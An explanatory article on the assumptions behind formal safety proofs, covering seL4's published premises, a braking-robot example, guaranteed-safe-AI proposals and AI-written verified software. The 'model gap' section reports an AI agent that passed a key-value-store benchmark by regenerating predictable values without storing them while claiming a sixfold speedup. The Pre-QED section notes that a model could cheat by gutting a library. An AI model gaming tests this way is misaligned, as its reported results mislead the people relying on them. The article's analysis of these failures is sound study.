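# How the assumptions behind AI safety proofs are checked against the real world

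## What a safety proof establishes and what it takes for granted

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never does something its designers have ruled out, such as a robot running into a shelf or one program reading another's memory. Engineers have written such proofs for operating systems, processors and robots, and some AI researchers now want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems. Every safety proof starts from premises, or assumptions, about the system, the machine it runs on and its surroundings, which the proof takes as given. If a premise is false in the real world, the system can still do harm even if the proof contains no errors. Much of the work of making a proof useful therefore consists of checking, separately from the proof, whether its premises are true.

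### Machine-checked proofs

In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes both the claim and the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks every step. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known proof checkers. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a theorem only if it follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest is meant for proofs whose author might be trying to cheat, a category in which the manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This check builds the proof in a sandbox and runs it through several independently written kernels. It still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the kernels, and that the sandbox is secure. The logic, kernels and sandbox belong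 to the trusted computing base, the parts of a verified system that people assume to be correct without proof. Someone also has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one they wanted, because Lean checks only that it has a proof.

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a newsletter article for programmers, ranks bugs in the checker as far rarer in practice than the other causes of failure, which are wrong properties and wrong assumptions. Its example of a wrong property involves a function meant to add one to a whole number. If the only property specified is that the function takes a whole number and returns a whole number, then a version that subtracts one is provably correct. The article illustrates wrong assumptions with binary search, a fast method for finding an entry in a list, which works only if the list is already in order.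 Most verified properties are similarly conditional, taking the form "if Y is true, then X is true" rather than "X is always true".

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) define a proof as a deduction about a formal model of a system, so no observation of a real system can refute a sound proof. A claim that a real system is secure, however, rests on observation. Their example is row-hammer, an attack on computer memory. Formal models of software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but row-hammer changes cells without writing to them. Using row-hammer against a verified system doesn't make the theorem false, but it undermines the belief that the theorem describes the real computer.

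### A robot that brakes in time

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s. Its brakes slow it at 2 m/s², and they act 0.2 s after its sensor registers an obstacle. The robot covers 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m during that delay. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m, so the robot needs 1.4 m to stop. Its software starts the stop when an obstacle is 1.5 m away, which leaves 10 cm to spare. This calculation is a complete safety proof, and a proof checker would accept a formal version of it.

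If someone mops the floor, the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² before its wheels slip. Braking then takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m, the whole stop takes 2.4 m, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it showed only that a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in time.

The 10 cm of slack absorbs some error in the premises, but errors in different premises add up. With everything else as stated, the robot still stops in time with a deceleration as low as 1.82 m/s², or with a delay as long as 0.25 s. A floor that allows only 1.9 m/s² is therefore safe by itself, as is a delay of 0.23 s, but together they increase the stopping distance to 1.51 m, and the robot touches the obstacle. Checking each premise separately against its own tolerance would miss this.

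### From the model to the deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express the conditional form of a guarantee as a formula in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* They write about cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls physical equipment), which include the robot.

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters stand for the following.

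| Symbol | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | the model of the system that engineers reason about | the equations for delay and braking |
| *x* | material from the design stage, such as training data or calibration logs | the test runs behind the figures 2 m/s² and 0.2 s |
| *Ĝ* | the abstract guarantee, a property of the model | the modelled robot stops within 1.5 m |
| *w* | the real system | the machine in the warehouse |
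| *e* | the conditions it meets in operation | the floor, the shelves, the people |
| *G* | the operational guarantee, a property of the real system | the machine does not hit anything |
| *u* | all four together: (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) | the machine and its surroundings, paired with the equations and test runs |
| *A* | the assumption, a statement about *u* | the real floor and brakes give at least the deceleration in the equations |

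If the model has the property, and the assumption *A* linking the model to the world is true, then the deployed system has the property too. Proof establishes only the first condition. *A* has to range over all four components because it relates numbers in the equations to quantities on the warehouse floor.

Li and colleagues' second example, which matters for machine learning, is the assumption of "no distribution shift". It holds if the data a system meets in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. Suppose the robot recognises obstacles with a neural network trained on pictures of dry, well-lit aisles. The network's measured error rate carries over to the night shift only if the images it receives then are statistically similar to those pictures.

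The definition also requires an assumption to be falsifiable. "Every part of the route allows 2 m/s²" qualifies because a technician can drive the route and measure. "The environment behaves reasonably" is too vague, since nobody could say what would violate it.

When *A* is false, the proof doesn't show whether the robot will hit anyone. The robot on the wet floor may go for weeks without a collision because nobody happens to stand in its path, so a month without one is weak evidence that *A* is true. *A* must also include every condition that safety depends on. If it mentions the floor but omits that people move, *A* can be true while the robot hits someone, which makes the implication from *A* to safety false.

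### Premises about surroundings, hardware and the meaning of "safe"

The robot's premises fall into three kinds, which call for different checks.

- The environment model describes the surroundings in which the proof applies. Here the floor is level and allows 2 m/s², and obstacles stand still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 1.2 m during the 1.2 s that the stop takes, so the two would need 2.6 m between them.
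- The hardware model describes the machine. The sensor registers every obstacle at 1.5 m or more, the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, the brakes act within 0.2 s, and the processor executes the software as its manual describes.
- The specification is the formal statement of what the proof shows. Here "safe" means that the robot comes to rest before it touches an obstacle ahead. The premise is that this is what the people in the warehouse mean by the word.

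The categories sometimes overlap. The assumed deceleration of 2 m/s² depends on both the brakes and the floor, so either worn brake pads or spilled water can make it false. A test on a dry factory floor checks the brakes but not the grip of a wet floor.

Researchers state some of these premises more often than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions, supporting 321 guarantees, from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned the model (how it simplifies the system, and where it is valid) and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. One would expect a larger share for sensing, since safety was the most common guarantee and a machine that misses obstacles can be unsafe. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted, in which case the premise about the robot's sensor would be the one most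 likely to go unstated.

### The model gap and the requirement gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two places where a correct proof can fail to reflect what people care about. The paper is about software that AI agents produce, but its terms apply to any verified system. An evaluator, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, judges an implementation *P* against written requirements *R* under an environment model *M*. *R* approximates the stakeholders' intent *I*, and *M* approximates the real world *W*.

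The model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. It arises when the model leaves out or misdescribes conditions that the system will meet, such as the wet floor. *M* includes the hardware as well as the surroundings, so a slow brake counts too. The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*. It arises when the specification leaves out or distorts something that people want. A robot that brakes to a halt 10 cm from a worker's knees meets its specification every time, but the worker may reasonably object. A robot that never leaves its charging station also meets the specification, even though it does no work.

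One case in the paper shows both gaps in a single program. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. The agent reported about six times the original throughput, and its program passed every correctness test, but the program was not storing the values. The benchmark generated them in a predictable sequence, so the program kept only the sequence's starting number and regenerated each value on request. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its clients put in. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, while real ones are not. Closing both gaps would have required both adding the missing requirement to *R* and making the test values less predictable.

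A sound proof establishes that *P* satisfies *R* in every execution that *M* allows. That statement does not mention *W* or *I*, so the proof cannot close the gap between *M* and *W* or the gap between *R* and *I*, however carefully it is derived. Comparing *M* with *W* requires measurement, and comparing *R* with *I* requires asking people. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page about a verified operating-system kernel, also acknowledges that some assumptions about the physical world always remain.

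A proof closes what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, in which the evaluator accepts a program that violates *R* in some situation *M* allows. A thousand test stops in the warehouse might miss the one combination of speed and distance at which the software fails. A proof covers every combination in the model, provided the trusted computing base is sound, so reviewers can focus on the premises rather than the code.

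### An older version of the same idea

Software engineers have had this structure for almost thirty years. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, published it in 1997 in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their conditions for a finished piece of requirements work, and at the centre stands

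*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

*K* is domain knowledge, meaning statements about the environment. *S* is a specification of the machine, *R* is the set of requirements, and ⊢ means that *R* can be derived from what is to its left. For the robot, *K* includes "this floor allows 2 m/s²", *S* is "apply the brakes within 0.2 s of an obstacle coming within 1.5 m", and *R* is "no collisions". Zave and Jackson use "specification" for the behaviour of the machine at its boundary with the world, but the specification in a safety proof is closer to their *R*.

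Zave and Jackson require a proof that *R* follows from *K* and *S*. They also require the statements in *K* to be validated as true of the environment, and the requirements to be validated as what the customer wants. By "validated" they mean "checked informally". The model gap and the requirement gap remain when those informal checks fall short. A further condition requires a proof that *K* and *S* do not contradict each other. As Jureta explains, anything follows from a contradiction, so without this condition an engineer could prove the robot safe at any speed by writing into *K* both that the floor always allows 2 m/s² and that it sometimes allows only 1 m/s².

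Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes *E* for *K* and distinguishes the two kinds of statement by grammatical mood. A requirement expresses a wish, and an environment assertion states a supposed fact. His example is a lift whose car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. The controller cuts the motor when a sensor reports the car 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car stops a quarter of an inch short. Like the robot's metre of braking distance, the 8 inches is a claim about machinery that someone has to check by measurement. Jackson adds that the assertions must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running in it, since the machine may change it. For example, warehouse workers who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping out in front of it.

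### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal to bring such proofs to AI, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), has the same structure. It describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model (*M* in the terms above) describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification (*R*) describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier (the evaluator) produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A cautious model of the warehouse would assume that the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² on every floor, so the robot would start braking at 2.5 m. It would then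 stop in time on the wet floor, though it would work more slowly. The proof would still rely on a premise about the floor, but a weaker one that an oil spill could still make false.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, and want the guarantee to reflect how likely that is. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers *n* steps, one should expect the system to meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which is itself a premise and has to come from evidence about how well the model matches the world.

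## Published lists of assumptions

A premise must be written down before anyone can check it, and many of the premises behind a large proof are contained in thousands of lines of formal definitions. A few projects therefore publish a list of them in ordinary language. The best-known list is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart). In 2009 its developers finished proving that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. They later proved two security properties: integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (it cannot read data without permission).

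### The seL4 list

seL4's developers assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct, along with a similar amount for each other type of processor. This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel and accesses the hardware directly. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code, since it starts from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent initial state. The verified code comes to about 10,000 lines.

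In an older version of the list, seL4's developers attributed both omissions to the limited resources of a research project. Such code can be verified. The developers had already proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, other groups had verified assembly code, and in 2026 MIT researchers proved a small teaching kernel, xv6, together with its assembly. Combining all such results in one framework is still hard, so people review these parts of seL4 by hand.

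The next entry concerns hardware management. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches, and recent translations from programs' addresses to physical addresses in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in the TLB, the program may be able to keep using the page. The seL4 proof leaves caches and the TLB out of its model. It assumes that the assembly code manages them correctly, and that they then have no effect on what the kernel does. The developers state these assumptions in formal logic in the proof files, where a reader can see exactly what each machine operation has to do. They also test them with suites that cover machine interfaces such as caching fairly densely, and they run hundreds of tests for every code change.

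The list must always include an assumption about the hardware, however much else is proved. The processor must behave as the formal model predicts, be free of tampering, and run within its operating conditions. The proof does not cover a cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory. Whoever buys and runs the machine is largely responsible for making sure this assumption holds.

The entry on virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory, is more subtle. seL4 uses virtual memory to protect the kernel from programs and programs from one another, and the proof covers that use in full. However, the kernel's own memory accesses go through the same mechanism. The model assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. One such condition might be that the kernel never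 removes the mapping for its own code. Isabelle, the proof checker, verifies each condition, but it can't check whether the developers thought of all of them. The developers acknowledge this and ask readers to trust them on it. The assumption therefore depends on their judgement, which testing the hardware would not check.

The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) leaves the most work to people who build systems on seL4. Disk controllers and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. Ordinary seL4 drivers run as user programs and can't break the kernel's security, but a driver that controls a DMA device can, so whoever builds the system must formally verify every such driver. On some architectures, a driver can also halt the machine by writing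 to a read-only hardware register, so the builder must verify that driver too or put a verified component in front of it. Many machines have a second memory-management unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the current proofs takes one into account. Since most computers use disks and networks, many systems that run seL4 probably don't fully satisfy this assumption.

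### A premise known to be false

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. seL4's developers write of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." For example, one program can learn about another from how long operations take, and the proof doesn't cover timing. The theorem is still valid, but it applies only to channels in the model. These are the storage channels inside the kernel, places where one program can leave data for another to find. People have to deal with timing channels empirically.

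Publishing a premise known to be false is more useful than leaving it out, because a reader worried about timing attacks can then see that the theorem doesn't address them and look for another defence.

A proof can also miss a storage channel if its model omits the place where the data is stored. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe a case from seL4's history in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*. The team completed its proof about information flow in November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work. In the accompanying paper, they warned that the theorem might miss a processor register that the kernel never reads and fails to clear when it switches between programs. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the ARMv6 platform that the team had verified. ARM processors have a small piece of state, the exclusive monitor, that supports safe updates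 to shared memory. The kernel didn't clear it on a switch, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The hardware model lacked this state because the kernel never used it. Within months, the team began a new proof over a much more detailed model of the ARM instruction set to find out whether the kernel failed to clear anything else.

The warning was accurate, but it did not lead anyone to check the platform before publication. After the discovery, it helped everyone see which premise had failed and what kind of state to look for next.

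### Trust in the logic and the tools

seL4's developers keep two premises apart from the rest. They assume that higher-order logic, in which they wrote the proof, is consistent, and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly. If the first were false, much of mathematics would be in trouble too. As for the second, Isabelle has a small trusted core, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The developers regard both premises as very likely true, and advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about the main list.

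That list used to include the compiler and the linker, which turn C source into the machine code that the processor runs. A proof about C code is little help if the compiler mistranslates the code. The team built an automatic check to prove that the kernel's machine code behaves as its C source should, so they did not have to prove the compiler itself correct. The check works only with suitable compiler settings. seL4's older list specified moderate optimisation levels.

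This replaced one trusted program with four others, SONOLAR, Z3, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4. The developers say that the first two give less assurance than the last two. The change still seems worthwhile, because a compiler bug that altered the kernel's behaviour would now go unnoticed only if the tools also made a mistake that hid it.

It's less clear which versions of seL4 have this check. It already existed for 32-bit ARM, and in May 2021 microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser's blog, announced it for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. The older list also names both architectures. But the current table of verified configurations lists "binary correctness" only for the Sabre Lite, an ARMv7 board, and not for RISC-V. Someone who wants to rely on the RISC-V version should probably ask the developers whether the check still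 passes, or run it.

### Which kernel the proofs cover

The choice of processor, board and build options is also an assumption, because seL4's developers have proved different things about different versions. The seL4 documentation lists nine configurations.

| Configuration | Board | Properties listed as proved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM | Sabre Lite | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness, user-level initialisation |
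| 32-bit ARM | IMX8MM-EVK | functional correctness |
| 32-bit ARM with hypervisor support | Tegra TK1; Odroid XU4 (two configurations) | functional correctness |
| 64-bit ARM | Jetson TX2 | functional correctness; integrity in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 | PC | functional correctness |
| Mixed-criticality versions (real-time features) | Sabre Lite; HiFive (two configurations) | in progress |

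On a PC, seL4 has the proof about C code but not the proofs of integrity and confidentiality, so describing it as "proved secure" could mislead PC users. "User-level initialisation" refers to setting up programs and their permissions once the kernel is running, not to the kernel's own startup, which none of the nine configurations covers.

The table is out of date in places. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, a talk at that year's seL4 summit, reported that the integrity proof for 64-bit ARM was complete and that confidentiality was next. Klein also reported that all 23 supported Arm boards had verification support, up from three a year earlier.

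Covering more versions is difficult because C build options can delete or replace parts of the source code before compilation, and the proof covers only what is left. The prover therefore has to treat each combination of options as a different program. Klein puts the number of possible kernels at 1,099,511,627,776 (2⁴⁰), the number that 40 independent on/off options would give. The remedy is to rewrite these options as ordinary if-statements, so that one proof can cover both cases. The compiler then removes the unused branch and produces the same machine code as before. For now, if a team changes an option outside the verified set, the theorem no longer applies, even if the change is reasonable.

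### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

seL4 took roughly twenty person-years to verify. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published proofs that took far less human work. As they reported in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern 239 entry points, which are small test programs that call a library.

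Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the pipeline.

1. It starts from a fuzz harness, a short program that developers have already written to feed generated bytes to the library in search of crashes.
2. A compiler turns the harness and library into a single RISC-V program. It adds checks that crash the program on an invalid memory access or on an operation that the C standard leaves undefined, so that these errors can't pass silently.
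3. Software combines this program with formal models of the RISC-V processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem to prove, which is essentially that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with a new theorem about the patched program.

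In the last step, the model could cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the pipeline penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for audit. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that fuzzing would be unlikely to reach.

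Each finished theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. It states that the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions, for every operating-system response and memory layout the model allows. According to Lim and colleagues, the trusted computing base has three parts.

- The harness and the exact theorem must express what people mean by "correct". Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually tries only one sequence of calls to the library.
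- The models of RISC-V and of a single-threaded Linux process must match real hardware and operating systems.
- The Rocq checker must be sound, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware that it runs on.

This list is much shorter than seL4's, partly because the project works on machine code from the start, so it needs no model of C and doesn't have to trust the compiler that built the library. All the libraries share the same models of the processor and of Linux, so validating these models supports all 239 theorems, and an error in them could undermine every one. In the essay *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, software engineering researcher Keles (2026) grants that working on machine code shrinks the trusted base but still calls what remains "huge". Keles argues that both models need their own validation, which the Rocq proofs can't provide.

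The bigger limitation for most users is that they don't run the program that was proved. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The proofs cover RISC-V programs with musl, a simpler C library, built in. Most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at run time to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Someone who compiles a patched library for a laptop gets different machine code with no proof, so they still have to trust the compiler. The bug fixes are still valuable to that person, and the RISC-V theorem is good evidence that the source code has few memory errors of the kind the harness can trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that the laptop version is free of them.

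Leip's post announces a proof by the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 that comes closer to ordinary use. It covers a complete run of an x86 Linux program with glibc built in, and its published premises are very specific.

- The processor matches the one in the team's development machine.
- A small library that Linux places in each process, the vDSO, is the version on the team's test system or is absent.
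- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's tuning settings.

The first premise is needed because glibc, at start-up, picks the fastest version of many routines for the processor it finds. On a different x86 processor it could choose different code, to which the proof might not apply. On the team's machine, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the same routine in musl on RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The theorem would also still hold if the program crashed or got stuck during start-up, before reaching its own code. The result is therefore narrow, but a reader can check most of the premises against an actual computer in a few minutes, which nobody can do with a premise like "the hardware works correctly".

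### How often researchers state their premises

These projects are unusual in publishing such lists. A survey by Li and colleagues indicates what is normal for robots, vehicles and other software-controlled machines. They chose 104 papers, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on checks during operation. From each paper they extracted the guarantees, the assumptions behind them, and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They then rewrote each assumption as a falsifiable statement, tried to express it in symbols, and labelled it by subject. Two people independently labelled a 10–20% sample to check consistency.

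The 423 assumptions work out at about four per paper. Since some concern more than one subject, they received 637 labels in all.

| Category | Share of labels | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | how the model simplifies the system (35.5%); where the model is valid (14.3%); neural networks (about 4%) |
| External constraints | 19.0% | simulators, maps and other ready-made tools (10.0%); surroundings and other agents (7.1%); human behaviour and faults (about 2%) |
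| Physical | 18.7% | starting conditions (6.0%); physics, actuators and timing (about 13%) |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors and perception |

Assumptions about perception (how software interprets sensor data) support claims of feasibility and performance more often than claims of safety. Assumptions about neural networks are rare under every type of guarantee. Those that occur usually describe something fixed in training, such as a limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Most papers treat a network like any other mathematical function, so if the system fails, readers can't tell from the paper whether the network lacked a property it was supposed to have.

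These shares come from a hand-picked set of papers and depend on how Li and colleagues defined their categories, so small differences between them mean little. The low figures for perception and networks are harder to attribute to these choices, since both technologies are common in the systems concerned.

Li and colleagues also give an example of how to do it properly. One paper they surveyed assumes that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive sensor measurements are missing. Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor takes a reading every 0.05 s, and one is due just as an obstacle comes within 1.5 m. If that reading is missing, the robot moves 0.1 m before the next one and has 1.4 m left, exactly the distance it needs to stop. If two in a row are missing, it has 1.3 m left and hits the obstacle. The robot's list should therefore include "at most one of any two consecutive readings is missing", which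 an engineer can check against the sensor's logs.

### Whether rigid premises do harm

Writing premises down has drawbacks as well. Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof's premises often restrict how people can use the system, and that users bear these restrictions whether or not they gain any security. Their main example is again seL4. Its information-flow theorem assumes that nobody uses the kernel's mechanism for delivering device interrupts, the signals a device sends when something has happened. Drivers must instead check each device repeatedly. The restriction makes sense for someone who needs strict isolation, because the kernel does not isolate one group of programs' interrupts from another's. But a builder who trusts everyone who wrote the programs, and wants to prevent only accidental leaks through memory, might reasonably leave interrupts on. The theorem then gives no assurance,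 even about memory. A weaker theorem that allows interrupts may well be true, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

A similar problem occurs in cryptography. Two researchers who wanted to prove the security of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added a message to the protocol so that standard proof techniques would apply. Their proof covers the modified protocol, which nobody had deployed and which takes longer to set up a connection. The proof doesn't show whether the original was secure or whether the added message stops any real attack.

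They also complain that such proofs are brittle, because a theorem with one false premise doesn't show how much protection remains. Murray and van Oorschot expect a large verified system to keep much of its value when one of its many premises fails, but they know of no way to measure how much.

seL4's developers see the same list as a saving, since reviewers can examine a few specific premises instead of thousands of lines of code. Murray and van Oorschot accept this benefit, and quote Klein's remark from 2009 that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation". seL4's record so far supports it, since seL4's developers report that since 2009 they have found functional defects only outside the verified code.

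However, a short list of assumptions can stand for a lot of material. "The hardware works as the formal model predicts" is a single entry, but the formal model of the ARM instruction set that Murray and van Oorschot examined is about 7,000 lines long. They found a discrepancy in it that no summary would have revealed. ARM's manual allows some instructions to produce an unknown value that may change from moment to moment, but the model represents it as one fixed constant. One could therefore prove that such an instruction always gives the same result, which is false of real processors. They thought the error was harmless for the theorem in question, but they had to read the definitions closely to reach that view. The theorems are also hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that it took about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough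 to give two lectures on it.

seL4's developers are right that a list shows reviewers where to look, though checking each entry may take more work than its length suggests. Murray and van Oorschot's objection about restrictions was strongest when a new proof took years of expert labour, because a builder who couldn't accept a premise was unlikely to get a theorem without it. New proofs are now becoming easier to get. Lim and colleagues note that the 64 MB limit in the Anthropic and Theorem proofs is a parameter, which someone can raise by generating a new theorem and having the agent prove it. If the same becomes possible for kernels, a builder who needs interrupts could ask for a theorem that allows them, provided such a theorem is true.

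As proofs become easier to produce, there will also be many more lists to check. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. People trusted older projects such as seL4 partly because other researchers had reviewed them at length and built on them. There are not enough reviewers to do that for every new proof, so Keles wants every claim of verification to state what the proof covers, what it leaves out and what it takes on trust.

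## What testing has found in verified software

A list of assumptions is also a prediction about where a system can fail. If the proof is sound and the list is complete, every bug should trace back to an assumption on the list, not to the behaviour that the proof covers. Researchers have tested this prediction by attacking verified programs as they would any others, mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on generated inputs to look for crashes.

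### 105 million runs of lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte: compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt by the programmer Kiran Gopinathan to break a program verified in Lean. Gopinathan removed the theorems, specifications and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours against six parts of the program. It used tools that report memory errors as they happen, and it wrote 48 hostile files modelled on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions,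 it found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that compiled Lean programs use to handle memory and files. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for a header. Arithmetic on a 64-bit machine wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, reads the file into them, and overwrites the memory beyond them. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it, because ZIP files record the size of their contents and lean-zip used that number without checking it.

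The other bug allows a denial of service. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes makes lean-zip try to allocate more memory than the computer has, and the program crashes. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file. The bug is in the archive parser, and the agents had proved nothing about that part of the code.

Both bugs start from the same unchecked number, so one check in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both files. The overflow could still have affected other Lean programs. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April, which also makes similar overflows crash the program instead of corrupting memory.

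People disagreed about whether any of this was a bug in a verified program. In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), ctmnt objected that Gopinathan had found no error in the proved code. ctmnt thought the runtime bug was worth finding but did not justify the title. The reply is that lean-zip was supposed to be a verified compression tool, and it had bugs.

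The critics are right that the theorem still holds. But someone who unpacks a stranger's file runs the parser and the runtime along with the proved code, and can't easily tell them apart. Gopinathan says at the start of the post that the parser was never verified, but then describes the stripped code, which included the parser, as purely verified. Keles observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A claim that named the proved modules would have avoided much of the dispute.

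### CompCert and three distributed systems

Earlier studies found much the same pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Since every program had only one correct output, any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes, as Gopinathan recalls, whereas every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimiser. They did find bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that reads the source code.

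*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. The researchers read the code and documentation, fuzzed the network and the file system, and checked whether bugs known from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs outside the protocols. They found no errors in the protocols themselves after looking for more than eight months, although mature unverified systems have many.

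| Location | Bugs | Examples of the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code for communication | 5 | one read returns a whole request; the network never loses or repeats a packet |
| Unverified code for disk storage | 3 | a crash can't interrupt a write halfway; a file that won't open doesn't exist |
| Resource limits | 3 | a message can be any size; the program never runs out of stack memory |
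| Specification | 2 | the stated property includes everything that applications rely on |
| Verification tools | 3 | a report of success means that the program is correct |

The first three rows make up the shim layer, Fonseca and colleagues' term for the part that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. The effects of the other two included stale results and, in one case, a server that restarted after a crash without its stored data.

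One resource bug fits the prediction less well. When a Verdi server comes back from being offline, it asks the leading server for the requests it missed. If it had missed about 200, the reply was too big for the returning server's buffer and crashed that server. If it had missed about 2,500, the leader failed to send the reply and stopped answering clients. After both bugs were fixed, a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests crashed the leader. This crash happened inside a function generated from verified code, which calls itself for each missing entry. Every call uses a little of the stack, a limited region of memory. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

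Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault in the runtime environment, which is reasonable, since the proof assumed unlimited memory. But a map of verified and unverified files won't show every place where a failure can occur, because a proof can cover some properties of a piece of code and leave others unexamined.

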